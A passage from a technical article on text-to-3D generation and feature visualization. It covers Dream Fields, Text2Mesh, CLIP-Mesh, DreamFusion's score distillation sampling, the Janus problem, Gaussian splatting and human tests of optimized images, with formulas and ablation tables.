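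The unlimited product fails here, but that doesn't mean it was a mistake in 2018, when it was used on flat visualizations of neurons. With a limit, the result depends partly on the target the experimenter chooses. For example, a higher $\tau$ makes the same cake smaller.

### Architecture, bounds and cameras

The new architecture has shortcuts between layers, normalization and smooth activation functions, and fewer weights than the original NeRF. It added 8 points when measured with B/32 but only 2 with LiT, which is within the margin of error. The scene bounds set the density to zero outside a cube and concentrate the sample points along each ray. They added 13 points with B/32 and 11 with LiT.

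Tracking the object's center lowered both scores, but the drops are small enough to be due to chance. Jain and colleagues kept tracking because objects otherwise drift away from the middle. Later papers therefore use 59.8% as the baseline, although a version without tracking scored 65.4%.

When an ablation table adds components one at a time, each component's measured effect depends on the ones added before it. Higher-frequency Fourier features seemed to hurt, but they were added when the scenes were still mostly haze, and Jain and colleagues liked the finer detail. The features' measured effect might have been different in another order. The table shows that the backgrounds and bounds mattered in this system when components were added in this order, but it doesn't measure how much each component contributes independently of that order.

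The only evidence on the range of camera directions is pictures of one bird. When the camera stayed in front, the front looked realistic but the other sides didn't. A narrow range of directions tended to produce flat objects, like billboards. Using the full circle of directions gave the best results, as expected from the argument about averages over views.

### The same model as guide and judge

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with three guides and three judges. Scores where the guide judged its own objects are in brackets.

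| Guide | Judged by B/32 | Judged by B/16 | Judged by LiT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP B/32 | (86.6%) | 74.2% | 42.8% |
| CLIP B/16 | 59.8% | (93.5%) | 35.6% |
| LiT | 59.5% | 66.7% | (88.9%) |
| None (real photographs) | 77.1% | 79.1% | 75.2% |

Each of the three models scored the objects optimized against it higher than real photographs, even when the objects were seen from a new camera angle. The optimizer had found patterns that suit one network, much like adversarial textures.

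Scoring the objects with a different model removes only part of this problem. Objects made with B/16 score 17 points lower than photographs when B/32 is the evaluator, but 40 points lower when LiT is. The two CLIP models were trained on the same images, so they probably share some weaknesses that LiT doesn't have. The ranking by eye also differed from the scores. LiT produced the most detailed objects, while those from B/32 were too smooth and simple, but B/16 scored the B/32 objects higher (74.2%, compared with 66.7% for LiT's).

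Longer optimization widens the gap. In runs guided by LiT and up to ten times as long, the training loss kept improving, but R-Precision measured with B/32 declined after 5,000 to 10,000 steps. Some of the added detail was unrealistic, such as floating text. The stopping point is therefore part of the method, and Jain and colleagues stopped their measured runs at 10,000 steps.

### Text2Mesh and CLIP-Mesh

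A mesh prevents haze and floating fragments because its surface is opaque and connected. Text2Mesh, by Michel and colleagues, also keeps the shape almost fixed. It starts with a finished mesh and a phrase such as "candle made of bark". A coordinate network with Fourier features maps each vertex to a color and a displacement of at most 0.1, for an object scaled to fit a box of size 1. The colors belong to the vertices, so there is no UV map.

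For the candle, they removed one component at a time:

- Without the network, optimizing colors and displacements directly gave a noisy surface.
- Without the Fourier features, the fine detail disappeared.
- Without random changes of perspective and crops, the result had nothing to do with the phrase.
- With a flat plane in place of the candle, the optimizer painted a picture on it and still got a high CLIP score.

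The last result shows that the starting mesh matters because CLIP alone doesn't require a candle to be shaped like one. Color can also hide poor geometry. When the optimizer could change only the colors, it painted false shading onto the surface and scored about as well as the full method. Text2Mesh therefore also scores a gray version of the object, where only the relief can improve the score. These comparisons show one result per version of the method, and the score comes from the same CLIP model that guided the optimization.

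Michel and colleagues also asked 57 people to rate eight results from 1 to 5. Text2Mesh averaged 3.90 for how natural the object looked, compared with 2.83 for a method that painted a flat picture inside the object's outline. People preferred the whole system, but the study didn't test its parts separately.

*CLIP-Mesh* (Khalid, Xie and colleagues, 2022) starts with a sphere of 600 vertices and optimizes its shape, texture and a normal map, which changes the shading without moving the surface. Before rendering, a differentiable subdivision rule turns the coarse mesh into a smooth surface. Because this rule is part of the parameterization, the vertices can't easily produce spikes or tangled triangles.

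When scenes were optimized against CLIP B/16 and scored with B/32, CLIP-Mesh reached 67.8% and Dream Fields 59.8%. CLIP-Mesh led the version of Dream Fields without center tracking by only 2.4 points. With the two CLIP models swapped, CLIP-Mesh scored 75.8% and Dream Fields 74.2%. CLIP-Mesh also needs less compute, taking 50 minutes per object on one older graphics card.

The CLIP-Mesh ablation adds components in order, with one object per caption:

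| Version | Judged by B/32 | Judged by L/14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic mesh | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| + subdivision | 47.7% | 53.5% |
| + random backgrounds | 47.7% | 58.8% |
| + random shifts of the object | 60.5% | 73.2% |
| + larger renderings | 62.7% | 70.5% |
| + predicted image target | 77.7% | 74.5% |

Random backgrounds made no difference when measured with B/32 and added 5 points when measured with L/14, compared with 20 points in Dream Fields. A likely explanation is that a mesh has no haze for the background to show through, so it already has most of the benefit that random backgrounds provide. If so, ablation results for one parameterization are a poor guide to results for another.

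Random shifts, the same jitter that suppresses noise in feature visualization, helped most. The random crops in Dream Fields also shift the picture but made little difference, perhaps because they came before the scene had a solid object in it.

The last row adds a second network that predicts, from the caption, the CLIP embedding of a matching image. The object then has to match this prediction as well as the caption. Khalid and colleagues trained the second network on embeddings from B/32, which also computes the scores in the middle column. That may be why the score rises by 15 points in that column but only 4 with L/14.

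Moving the sphere's vertices can't open a hole in it, so it can't become a ring or form the handle of a cup. Using a mesh also doesn't prevent the odd results of optimizing against CLIP. For example, an optimized Mount Everest has the word "Everest" written on its side, and a pyramid has small people on it.

### Voxel grids

A voxel grid is the 3D version of a pixel image and stores a density and a color at each point. Jain and colleagues tried one with 128 points along each side, or 8.4 million values. Even with random backgrounds, bounds and the transmittance loss, it still produced a lot of haze and scored 37.0%, against 59.8% for the radiance field. They took this as evidence that the neural network helps, as it does when a CPPN suppresses noise in a flat image.

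In *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*, Lee and Chang (2022) compared explicit and implicit voxel grids on the same captions and got very different results. An explicit grid stores its values directly, while in an implicit grid, small networks compute the values from each grid point's position. All the systems below used CLIP B/16 to guide the optimization and B/32 to evaluate the results.

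| Parameterization | CLIP R-Precision |
| --- | --- |
| Voxel grid by Jain and colleagues | 37.0% |
| Dream Fields | 59.8% |
| Explicit grid by Lee and Chang | 83.0% |
| Implicit grid by Lee and Chang | 88.2% |

The two explicit grids are nearly the same parameterization, yet their scores differ by 46 points. Lee and Chang scored many altered copies of each picture per step, with random colors, shifts, missing patches and changes of perspective. They also added losses for smoothness and for keeping matter within a central sphere. Their result shows that an explicit grid can do well with enough help from the objective and the random transformations, and that the advantage Jain and colleagues found for a neural network was specific to their system. This is consistent with the ablation by Jain and colleagues, which held the rest of that system fixed.

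Lee and Chang still got better shapes from the networks. For a jar of honey, the implicit grid produced a whole jar, while the explicit grid produced an incomplete one. But the scores differed by only eight objects out of 153, and the two versions also differed in resolution and in their use of perspective changes.

When Lee and Chang used random transformations without the sphere loss, the explicit grid stayed empty. They suspect that a nearly empty scene gives CLIP nothing to improve, and the measured gradients were indeed close to zero. The sphere loss forces some matter to appear and is turned off later in the run. With neither the sphere loss nor the transformations, the scene filled with floating clouds.

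Optimizing against the larger CLIP model, L/14, alone produced noise, perhaps because it is easier to find meaningless images that score highly on L/14 than on a smaller model. Adding L/14 alongside a smaller model partway through the run often added fine detail.

Both grids scored higher than the 77.1% for real photographs, but this doesn't make them more realistic. An optimized object can consist of little except what its caption mentions, without the other things that appear in a photograph. Lee and Chang found that cats and zebras still had the wrong shape, with the same features repeated on several sides. R-Precision can't detect this if each view separately matches the caption.

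They also attribute much of the quality of the published Dream Fields pictures to LiT, since their own runs with ordinary CLIP models looked far worse. Jain and colleagues measured scores of 59.5% and 59.8% for the two guides. An obvious visual difference can therefore fail to show up in the score. This matters for later comparisons that rely on it, including the retest of Dream Fields in the work on DreamFusion, which uses a diffusion model as its guide.

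## Benchmarks of 3D scenes optimized against diffusion models

Optimizers easily find pictures that CLIP scores highly but that look wrong to people. An image diffusion model has learned to produce whole pictures, so optimizing against one might give fewer such results. Nine months after Dream Fields, four of its five authors tested this idea in *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022). They again optimized a neural radiance field (NeRF) to match a caption, but took the gradient from a diffusion model instead of CLIP. They describe the scene as a differentiable image parameterization, a term from the 2018 article, and call their procedure "DeepDream-like".

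### Predicting noise

To train a diffusion model, a program takes an image $x$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size and mixes the two:

$$z_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon, \qquad \alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$$

The noise level $t$ runs from 0, where $z_t$ is almost the clean image, to 1, where it is almost pure noise. A network called a U-Net receives $z_t$, $t$ and the caption $y$, and returns a prediction $\hat\epsilon$ of the noise. Training minimizes the average squared error, with a weight $w(t)$ for each noise level:

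$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[ w(t) \, \lVert \hat\epsilon(z_t; y, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2 \right]$$

To generate an image, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time.

The prediction also indicates how to change a noisy image to make it more plausible. If $p_t$ is the probability density of noisy images at level $t$, then $-\hat\epsilon/\sigma_t$ approximates the score, which is the gradient of $\log p_t$.

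Most image generators exaggerate the effect of the caption with classifier-free guidance. The program runs the network with and without the caption and combines the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = (1 + \omega)\,\epsilon_{\text{caption}} - \omega\,\epsilon_{\text{no caption}}$$

With a guidance weight $\omega$ of 100, predictions of 0.60 with the caption and 0.61 without it give $101 \times 0.60 - 100 \times 0.61 = -0.40$, so a difference of 0.01 between the two predictions moves the result by about 1.

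### Score distillation sampling

Ordinary sampling from a diffusion model produces pixels, whereas Poole and colleagues wanted the parameters of a scene. They first tried keeping the model frozen and minimizing its own training loss with $x = g(\theta)$. The chain rule gives a gradient with three factors (constants are absorbed into $w$):

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[ w(t)\,(\hat\epsilon - \epsilon)\,\frac{\partial \hat\epsilon}{\partial z_t}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta} \right]$$

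The factor $\hat\epsilon - \epsilon$ is the error in the predicted noise. The next factor is the U-Net Jacobian, which gives how the prediction changes with the noisy image. The last factor comes from the parameterization and appears in every method that optimizes $\theta$.

The full gradient didn't produce realistic images even when $\theta$ was just the pixels. Poole and colleagues point to the U-Net Jacobian, which is expensive to compute and behaves badly at low noise levels. They simply left it out:

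$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SDS}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[ w(t)\,(\hat\epsilon - \epsilon)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta} \right]$$

This is score distillation sampling (SDS). At about the same time, Graikos and colleagues got the full gradient to work by carefully choosing the sequence of noise levels, but Poole and colleagues found that approach brittle.

The remaining formula has a simple interpretation. Let $\hat x$ be the clean image that the predicted noise implies, so that $z_t = \alpha_t \hat x + \sigma_t \hat\epsilon$. Comparing this with the first formula for $z_t$ gives

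$$\hat\epsilon - \epsilon = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,(x - \hat x)$$

Gradient descent therefore pulls the rendering toward the model's estimate of the clean image. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 0.5, with $\alpha_t = 0.8$, $\sigma_t = 0.6$ and a noise value of 1, the noisy pixel is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.0$. If the model predicts noise of 0.6, the implied clean brightness is $(1.0 - 0.6 \times 0.6)/0.8 = 0.8$. The prediction error is $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$, so a descent step brightens the pixel.

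Leaving out a factor means that SDS no longer follows the gradient of the training loss. But it does follow the gradient of another quantity. Let $q_t$ be the distribution of noisy copies of the rendering, a Gaussian centered on $\alpha_t x$. Its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's distribution is

$$\text{KL}(q_t \,\Vert\, p_t) = \mathbb{E}_{q_t}\left[\log q_t - \log p_t\right]$$

The average of $\log q_t$ depends only on the spread of the Gaussian, which $\theta$ can't change. Only $-\log p_t$ contributes, and replacing its gradient with the model's score gives

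$$\nabla_\theta \text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,\hat\epsilon\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

Multiplying by $w(t)\,\sigma_t/\alpha_t$ gives the SDS formula without the $-\epsilon$ term. Subtracting $\epsilon$ doesn't change the average, because the noise has mean zero and doesn't depend on the rendering. It also makes the estimates vary less, since $\hat\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ are usually similar.

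The derivation assumes that the network's predictions are accurate scores. Guidance also changes the density that SDS targets. With $\omega = 100$, this density is proportional to $p(z_t \mid y)^{101}/p(z_t)^{100}$, which strongly favors images that are much more likely with the caption than without it.

The earlier methods, feature visualization and Dream Fields, get the pixel gradient by backpropagating through the guiding network, which is where checkerboard patterns arise. SDS instead gets it from the network's ordinary output. This should remove one source of noise, though not completely for later systems that use Stable Diffusion. That model works on compressed images, so the gradient still has to pass back through the network that compresses them.

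The paper also tries SDS on a flat image constrained to be symmetrical. The parameters describe half of the picture, and $g$ adds the mirror image. The result is a tree frog in a sweater. Ordinary pixel sampling has no direct way to guarantee this symmetry.

### One iteration of DreamFusion

The guide is Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google. DreamFusion uses only its base network, which works at 64 × 64 pixels. The scene is a coordinate network that returns a density and the material's own color at each point, and the renderer adds the lighting. One iteration goes as follows:

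1. The program picks a random camera position, from 10 degrees below the horizontal to directly overhead, and usually puts a light on the same side of the object.
2. It renders a 64 × 64 picture. After the first 1,000 iterations, 37.5% of the pictures show the object lit and in color, 37.5% show it lit but white, and 25% show the colors without lighting.
3. It adds a phrase to the caption to match the camera: "overhead view" above 60 degrees, and otherwise "front view", "side view" or "back view".
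4. It adds noise at a random level between 0.02 and 0.98, and Imagen predicts the noise with a guidance weight of 100.
5. The prediction error passes back through the renderer to the scene network, and an optimizer updates the weights.

A run of 15,000 iterations takes about 1.5 hours on four TPU chips. Each chip handles a different view at each iteration, so Imagen processes 60,000 images per object. Rendering takes up about half of the running time.

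The white pictures prevent the optimizer from painting an object onto a flat surface. With the usual lamp settings, a white surface has a brightness of 1.0 where it faces the light, 0.55 where it is tilted by 60 degrees and 0.1 where it faces away. This shading makes a squirrel-shaped object recognizable in white, whereas a squirrel painted on a flat board disappears. Text2Mesh used a gray version of its objects for a similar reason.

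DreamFusion penalizes opacity, as Dream Fields did, and starts with a small cloud of density in the middle of the scene.

### What color scores miss

Poole and colleagues scored DreamFusion's scenes with R-Precision on the 153 captions from the Dream Fields test, scoring color renders and untextured white renders separately. They also reimplemented Dream Fields with DreamFusion's 3D representation and optimized it against CLIP B/16.

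| Images | Color, judged by B/32 | White, judged by B/32 | White, judged by L/14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real photographs | 77.1% | – | – |
| CLIP-Mesh | 67.8% | – | – |
| Dream Fields, reimplemented | 78.6% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| DreamFusion | 75.1% | 42.5% | 58.5% |

In color, the reimplemented Dream Fields scores higher than both DreamFusion and photographs. When its scenes are rendered without color, the scoring model picks the right caption 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random guessing among 153 captions. Almost all of Dream Fields' success came from surface patterns. Both systems represent scenes with NeRF, so NeRF can't be the reason for this.

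An ablation of DreamFusion shows the same problem within one system. The simplest version scored highest on unlit colors but produced the worst shape, a bulldog with several heads and flat geometry. Adding view phrases, lighting and white renderings improved the shape and raised the score for lit, colored pictures by 12.5 points.

A color score is therefore weak evidence about a 3D object unless it is paired with a measurement that surface color can't improve. The white score is better but also has weaknesses. DreamFusion renders white pictures during optimization, so this part of the test favors it. The optimizer can also carve a color pattern into the surface, as it did with the skull and crossbones on the bulldog's pirate hat. Neither score detects a second face on the back of a head, because R-Precision is computed on each view separately.

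### Oversaturation, low diversity and variational score distillation

SDS tends to produce smooth surfaces and garish colors, and different random starts give nearly the same object. To see part of the reason for the smoothness, suppose a pixel is dark (0.2) in half of the images that fit a caption and bright (0.8) in the other half. When heavy noise hides which kind of image it is, the best guess is near 0.5, so SDS pulls the pixel toward gray. A large guidance weight counteracts this by exaggerating whatever the caption implies, but it can also exaggerate the colors. DreamFusion uses a weight of 100, while image generators typically use weights between 5 and 30.

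The low diversity probably comes from the KL divergence, which penalizes renderings that are unlikely under the model but doesn't penalize ignoring other likely images. The optimization can therefore settle on one typical corgi. Poole and colleagues add that the model's distribution may have few separate peaks at high noise levels.

Variational score distillation, or VSD, addresses both problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *ProlificDreamer*, optimize a distribution of scenes, represented by one to four examples. A second network learns to predict the noise in noisy pictures of these scenes, and its prediction $\epsilon_\phi$ replaces the true noise:

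$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{VSD}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon,c}\left[ w(t)\,(\hat\epsilon - \epsilon_\phi)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta} \right]$$

Here $c$ is the camera position. The second network is a copy of the diffusion model with a small set of extra trainable weights, and the program alternates between updating this network and updating the scenes. If the distribution contains a single scene and the second network models that scene perfectly, it can compute the noise exactly as $(z_t - \alpha_t x)/\sigma_t$, so $\epsilon_\phi = \epsilon$ and VSD becomes SDS.

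In practice, VSD differs from SDS even with one scene, because the second network's noise predictions are only approximate. For example, when the rendering is too smooth, both networks may predict similar noise for the parts that look right, so the gradient remains mainly where noisy renderings differ from noisy realistic images. VSD works with a guidance weight of 7.5, which is common for image generation.

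The cleanest comparison of VSD with SDS sets $g(\theta) = \theta$, so that both methods generate a flat image instead of a 3D scene and any difference comes from the objective. For a hamburger, a horse and a monster truck, SDS gave poor pictures with both small and large guidance weights, while VSD gave realistic ones with a weight of 7.5. The comparison covers only three captions, and the results were judged by eye.

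The source of the improvement in 3D is less clear. Besides using VSD, ProlificDreamer renders at up to 512 × 512 pixels instead of 64 × 64, and later in the run it uses only noise levels below 0.5. In an ablation on an elephant skull, the higher resolution, the new noise levels and VSD each added detail. The comparisons with earlier systems don't isolate the effect of VSD, because they use pictures from those systems' papers, which were made with other diffusion models. For the shape of a mesh, VSD gave no more detail than SDS, and ProlificDreamer uses SDS there because it takes less compute.

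VSD takes hours per object. It also doesn't prevent repeated faces, as the ProlificDreamer paper acknowledges.

### Repeated faces

A generated corgi may have a face on the front, another on the back and sometimes more on the sides. Researchers call this the Janus problem, after the Roman god with two faces. SDS makes it likely because each step evaluates a single view. A picture of a corgi's face fits the caption "a corgi" very well, and the objective doesn't account for whether the corgi already has a face on the other side.

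The survey *Text-to-3D Shape Generation* (2024) traces the problem to the photographs used to train image models, which probably show too many objects from the front. Adding phrases such as "back view" to the prompt helps only partly. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D* (Fei, Parameshwara and colleagues, 2024) explains why these phrases help at all: people roughly agree on what counts as the front of a corgi, and captions on the internet reflect this. Most images that Stable Diffusion generates for "a corgi, front view" show the corgi facing the camera. But a few phrases have to cover every camera angle, and the generated images sometimes don't match them. The model may also generate a corgi seen from behind with its head turned, which is a valid back view but can lead the optimizer to add a face.

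Until then, most papers had shown selected pictures. Fei and colleagues measured the problem, checked their measurements against human ratings, and found that most leading methods produced repeated parts more than half the time, even for simple captions. The methods did worse on animals than on objects. Four of them, including DreamFusion and ProlificDreamer, had no public code, so they tested other people's versions, which may do worse than the originals.

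One fix is to give the diffusion model information about the shape. In *Let 2D Diffusion Model Know 3D-Consistency for Robust Text-to-3D Generation*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2023) first generate one image from the caption, then use a separate 3D model to turn it into a rough point cloud. At each step, the program calculates the distance of these points from the current camera and gives the resulting depth map to the diffusion model along with the caption. The depth map of the back of a head has no nose, so a face would not match it. The initial image also settles details that the caption leaves open, such as whether "a cute cat" is black or white. Without it, the diffusion model may steer different sides of the cat toward different colors.

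Another approach uses a diffusion model that generates several views together. MVDream, which Fei and colleagues build on, was trained on ordinary images and on pictures of 3D models with known camera positions. When four views must show the same corgi, a second face is an obvious mistake. MVDream's results are less varied and less realistic because its 3D training data are limited, so Fei and colleagues add 1,000 steps in which Stable Diffusion also contributes to the gradient. This makes the objects more realistic, but Stable Diffusion's bias also brings back some repeated faces.

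The bias can also be corrected in the probabilities. *RecDreamer* (2025) multiplies the image model's density $p$ by a correction $r$ that makes all poses equally likely. If a model generated front, side and back views 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, for example, $r$ would be proportional to 1/0.80, 1/0.15 and 1/0.05, so a back view would count 16 times as much as a front view. Since

$$\nabla \log(p \, r) = \nabla \log p + \nabla \log r$$

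the correction just adds a term to the score. Calculating it requires a classifier that recognizes the pose in a picture. This makes the mix of poses even, but a caption with an unusual subject still depends on how well the classifier recognizes its front and back.

Two other methods steer the diffusion model's internal features to suit the camera position, and both count failures directly. *Improving Viewpoint Consistency in 3D Generation via Structure Feature and CLIP Guidance* (2024) generated objects from 20 captions and counted those with inconsistent parts, because the usual metrics don't detect them. It reports a significant reduction in such objects. *Structural Energy-Guided Sampling for View-Consistent Text-to-3D* (2025) compares DreamFusion with and without its guidance on two versions of Stable Diffusion, but uses only one caption and five random starts, so a single object changes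 the failure rate by 20 percentage points. Its pictures show facial features disappearing from the back of the head, but failures remain at angles between the front and the side.

### Guidance schedules

The guidance weight can change during optimization. Lee, Kim and Cho (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Training-Free Techniques*, compared weights of 10, 50 and 100 in MVDream and found that larger weights gave bigger objects with rougher surfaces. Because the overall shape forms early and the surface detail later, they lowered the weight evenly from 100 to 10 over 10,000 iterations. The objects stayed large, and their surfaces were about as smooth as with a constant weight of 10.

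They combined this with a schedule for FreeU, a technique that strengthens or weakens some of the U-Net's internal features. Stronger features add detail but can distort the object. The schedule therefore weakens them at high noise levels, which determine the shape, and strengthens them at low ones.

Twenty people compared results for ten captions with and without the two schedules, and preferred the scheduled version in 69% of the 200 responses. This supports the combination but doesn't show how much the guidance schedule contributes. The baseline was also weaker than the usual MVDream, because memory limits forced Lee and colleagues to render at 32 and then 100 pixels wide instead of 64 and then 256.

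High guidance early in the run can lock in mistakes. In one failed example, a bulldog got a detailed hat but lacked proper hind legs, apparently because the caption emphasized the hat. In another, a ghost that was supposed to eat a hamburger had the hamburger on its head. The guidance schedule made little difference when the diffusion model also received a reference image.

### Gaussian splatting

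These repairs all change where the gradient comes from, while changing the parameterization affects what the optimizer can do with it. Gaussian splatting, which Kerbl and colleagues introduced for reconstructing scenes from photographs, replaces the coordinate network with a large set of 3D Gaussians, which are soft, colored blobs. The optimizer adjusts each Gaussian's position, size, orientation, color and opacity.

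The renderer projects the blobs onto the picture and blends them from front to back with the same formula as for the segments of a NeRF ray. Blob $i$ has this opacity at pixel $p$:

$$\alpha_i = o_i \, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(p - \mu_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} (p - \mu_i)}$$

Here $o_i$ is the blob's maximum opacity, $\mu_i$ its center in the picture, and $\Sigma_i$ its size and direction. A round blob with a maximum opacity of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2 pixels has an opacity of 0.49 at 2 pixels from its center, 0.11 at 4 pixels and about 0.000003 at 10 pixels. A pixel 10 pixels away therefore has almost no effect on this blob's gradient.

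A coordinate network's shared weights favor smooth shapes, while the blobs can move independently. Fei and colleagues found that a plain version left small blobs floating between the object and the camera. They reduced these by penalizing the picture's mean opacity, the same quantity $m$ the 2018 article used for semi-transparent images. Their system was at least twice as fast as methods that didn't use Gaussian splatting, and its scores were competitive. This compares whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the speed of the parameterization.

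The number of blobs must grow during the run. In reconstruction, the program splits a blob when the gradient on its position exceeds a threshold. SDS gradients are noisy, so a low threshold creates far too many blobs and a high one leaves the object blurry. *Text-to-3D using Gaussian Splatting* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a high threshold and also adds blobs between close neighbors to fill holes.

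Chen and colleagues chose Gaussians mainly because their positions are explicit. The Gaussians' centers form a point cloud, so Point-E, a diffusion model trained on point clouds, can supply a gradient for the positions directly, while an image diffusion model supplies another through the renderer. This is harder with a NeRF, whose weights don't correspond to particular points. Guidance from Point-E gives the object a sensible rough shape and reduces repeated faces, but it interferes with fine detail, so Chen and colleagues turn it off for the final stage.

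Gaussian splatting helps with the repeated-face problem only indirectly, because the image model is equally biased toward front views whether the scene consists of blobs, triangles or network weights. Fei and colleagues therefore treat the parameterization as irrelevant to their analysis of the cause.

### Paint-it

Paint-it keeps the mesh fixed and optimizes its surface, as the Lucid demonstration did. Its textures describe color, roughness and other material properties, so the object responds properly to new lighting. According to the survey *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (Perla, Zhang and Mahdavi-Amiri, 2026), applying SDS directly to the texels gave noisy and blurry textures because some parts of the surface receive more gradient than others. Paint-it therefore optimizes the weights of a small convolutional network that outputs the textures.

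The preconditioner $JJ^\top$ explains why this could help. With independent texels, a gradient at one texel changes only that texel, so rarely visible parts of the surface keep the noise from their few updates. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a gradient from one visible area also changes the texture elsewhere. Patterns common to many views add up, while the random part of the SDS gradient tends to cancel.

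According to Perla and colleagues, Paint-it's convolutional network filters out high-frequency noise and makes coarse structure appear before detail. Paint-it converges faster than earlier distillation methods and produces finer details, including text and engravings. Comparing the network with raw texels is close to a controlled test of parameterization, since both can use the same objective. But raw texels are a weak baseline. Lucid's mesh textures used rescaled Fourier coefficients, which also favor coarse structure. Comparing the network with those would show whether it adds anything more.

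### Direct 3D generators

A lack of 3D training data motivated DreamFusion. In 2024, Fei and colleagues still judged that optimization gave more appealing results and could handle more complex captions than generators such as Point-E and Shap-E, which were trained on 3D models. Larger collections have since made direct generation much more practical. Objaverse-XL has over 10 million 3D objects, and TexVerse has about 858,000 objects with high-resolution textures, of which 158,000 include full material properties.

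The systems that Perla and colleagues describe in 2026 generate a new object without optimizing a scene for each caption:

- Hunyuan3D first generates a shape and then paints it. Later versions also produce material maps.
- Seed3D generates the shape, then pictures of its surface from several directions, and finally fills in the parts of the texture that those pictures miss.
- CLAY combines a large model for shapes with a diffusion model that produces material maps about 2,000 pixels wide.
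- Rodin, Tripo and Meshy are commercial services that turn text or an image into a textured object ready for export.

Speed is the clearest advantage of methods without per-object optimization. The available times were measured on different tasks and hardware, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Method | Output | Reported time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DreamFusion | New object | 1.5 hours on four TPU chips |
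| ProlificDreamer | New object | Hours |
| MVDream with both schedules | New object | About 2 hours on one consumer graphics card |
| Texture optimization in general | Texture for an existing mesh | Several minutes to tens of minutes |
| Make-A-Texture | Texture for an existing mesh | 3 seconds |

Make-A-Texture gives up some detail for speed. It paints a mesh from several directions with an image diffusion model instead of generating a texture with a model trained on 3D data, so its running time doesn't show how fast Hunyuan3D or the commercial services are.

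The evidence on quality is less direct. A generator trained on 3D models has learned which parts belong on which side, which should prevent many repeated faces. But much of its training data is synthetic, and Perla and colleagues note that textures from such models can look computer-generated. Optimization against an image model draws on far more photographs. It also fits one shared texture to many views, which can prevent visible breaks between them.

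The least settled question is whether people prefer optimized scenes to directly generated ones. The study of guidance schedules that reported a 69% preference compared two versions of an optimization method, so its result can't rank optimization against direct generation. Perla and colleagues don't rank the two approaches by a shared preference score either. They note that commercial systems often disclose little about their training data and evaluation, and they call for reproducible benchmarks. A fair test would use the same captions and the same budget for choosing the best of several attempts. It would also ask people about shape and surface separately, which DreamFusion's results show is important.

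### Where optimization is still useful

Optimization through a renderer remains common for tasks where a user already has an object or wants something that a general generator wasn't trained to provide. Perla and colleagues describe several such uses:

- TextureDreamer takes three to five photographs of a real object and transfers its appearance to a different mesh, using VSD.
- 3D Paintbrush learns where on an object a local edit such as a "superman emblem" belongs, and changes only that area.
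- SceneTex optimizes the surfaces of a whole room together so that the walls and furniture share a style.
- DreamMat and FlashTex separate the material from the lighting, so that a texture doesn't contain permanent highlights and shadows.

Newer systems often rely less on optimization. FlashTex first generates images of the mesh from several directions under known lighting, then optimizes the texture to match them. VideoMat uses a video model to generate consistent views, estimates material maps from these views, and refines the maps using a renderer that simulates the paths of light. The diffusion model supplies images to match, much like the photographs in the original use of NeRF, so the optimizer has a more definite target than with SDS.

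MaPa applies this approach to procedural materials, which are sets of rules like those artists use in Blender, rather than to a texture image. It divides a mesh into parts and gives each part a material. The optimizer adjusts settings such as the color, roughness and scale of a pattern until the renderings match generated pictures. An artist can then change those settings by hand, which would be much harder with the weights of a network or millions of texels.

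## Tests with human observers and recorded neurons

A 3D object generated from a caption succeeds if people like it and can use it, but a feature visualization is supposed to show what a unit in a network (a channel or a class output) responds to, and an attractive picture can fail at that. The more tightly a parameterization constrains the image, the harder it is to tell whether the image shows what the unit responds to or just what the parameterization can draw.

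Supporters of strong constraints can argue that people mostly want to know how a network handles photographs, which contain little of the noise that plain gradient ascent produces, so it makes sense to search among photograph-like images. But constraints also add structure that isn't needed to activate the unit. A CPPN tends to produce glowing bands for any channel, and a generator trained on photographs may produce a whole dog when fur alone would activate the unit. Fel and colleagues, who designed one of the strongest constraints, acknowledge that exposing a network's misleading cues may require images that depart from the statistics of photographs.

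This disagreement has a testable part. If the images reflected only the parameterization, studying them wouldn't help anyone predict how a particular unit responds.

### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes the first such test on channels inside a network. Participants looked at nine reference images that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and nine that activated it very little, and chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The reference images were either optimized images or photographs, and a control condition had none. The optimized images were made in Lucid with the settings from the 2017 *Feature Visualization* article, so they used the Fourier parameterization.

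Ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with optimized images, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no reference images. The 82% accuracy is good evidence that the optimized images carry information about individual channels, which can't come from the parameterization alone. But people made more than twice as many errors with optimized images as with photographs, and took about 3.7 seconds longer to answer correctly.

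A second experiment tested other channels with 23 participants, 13 of them non-experts. Experts did no better than non-experts. With the same arrangement of 18 reference images, accuracy was 72% for optimized images and 91% for photographs. In the first experiment, channels that the researchers had picked for their clear visualizations weren't significantly easier than random ones, so selective publication doesn't explain much.

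The test favors photographs in one respect, because the two images that participants choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should concern natural inputs. That is reasonable, but it means an optimized image gets no credit for revealing a response that no photograph triggers.

### Covering part of a photograph

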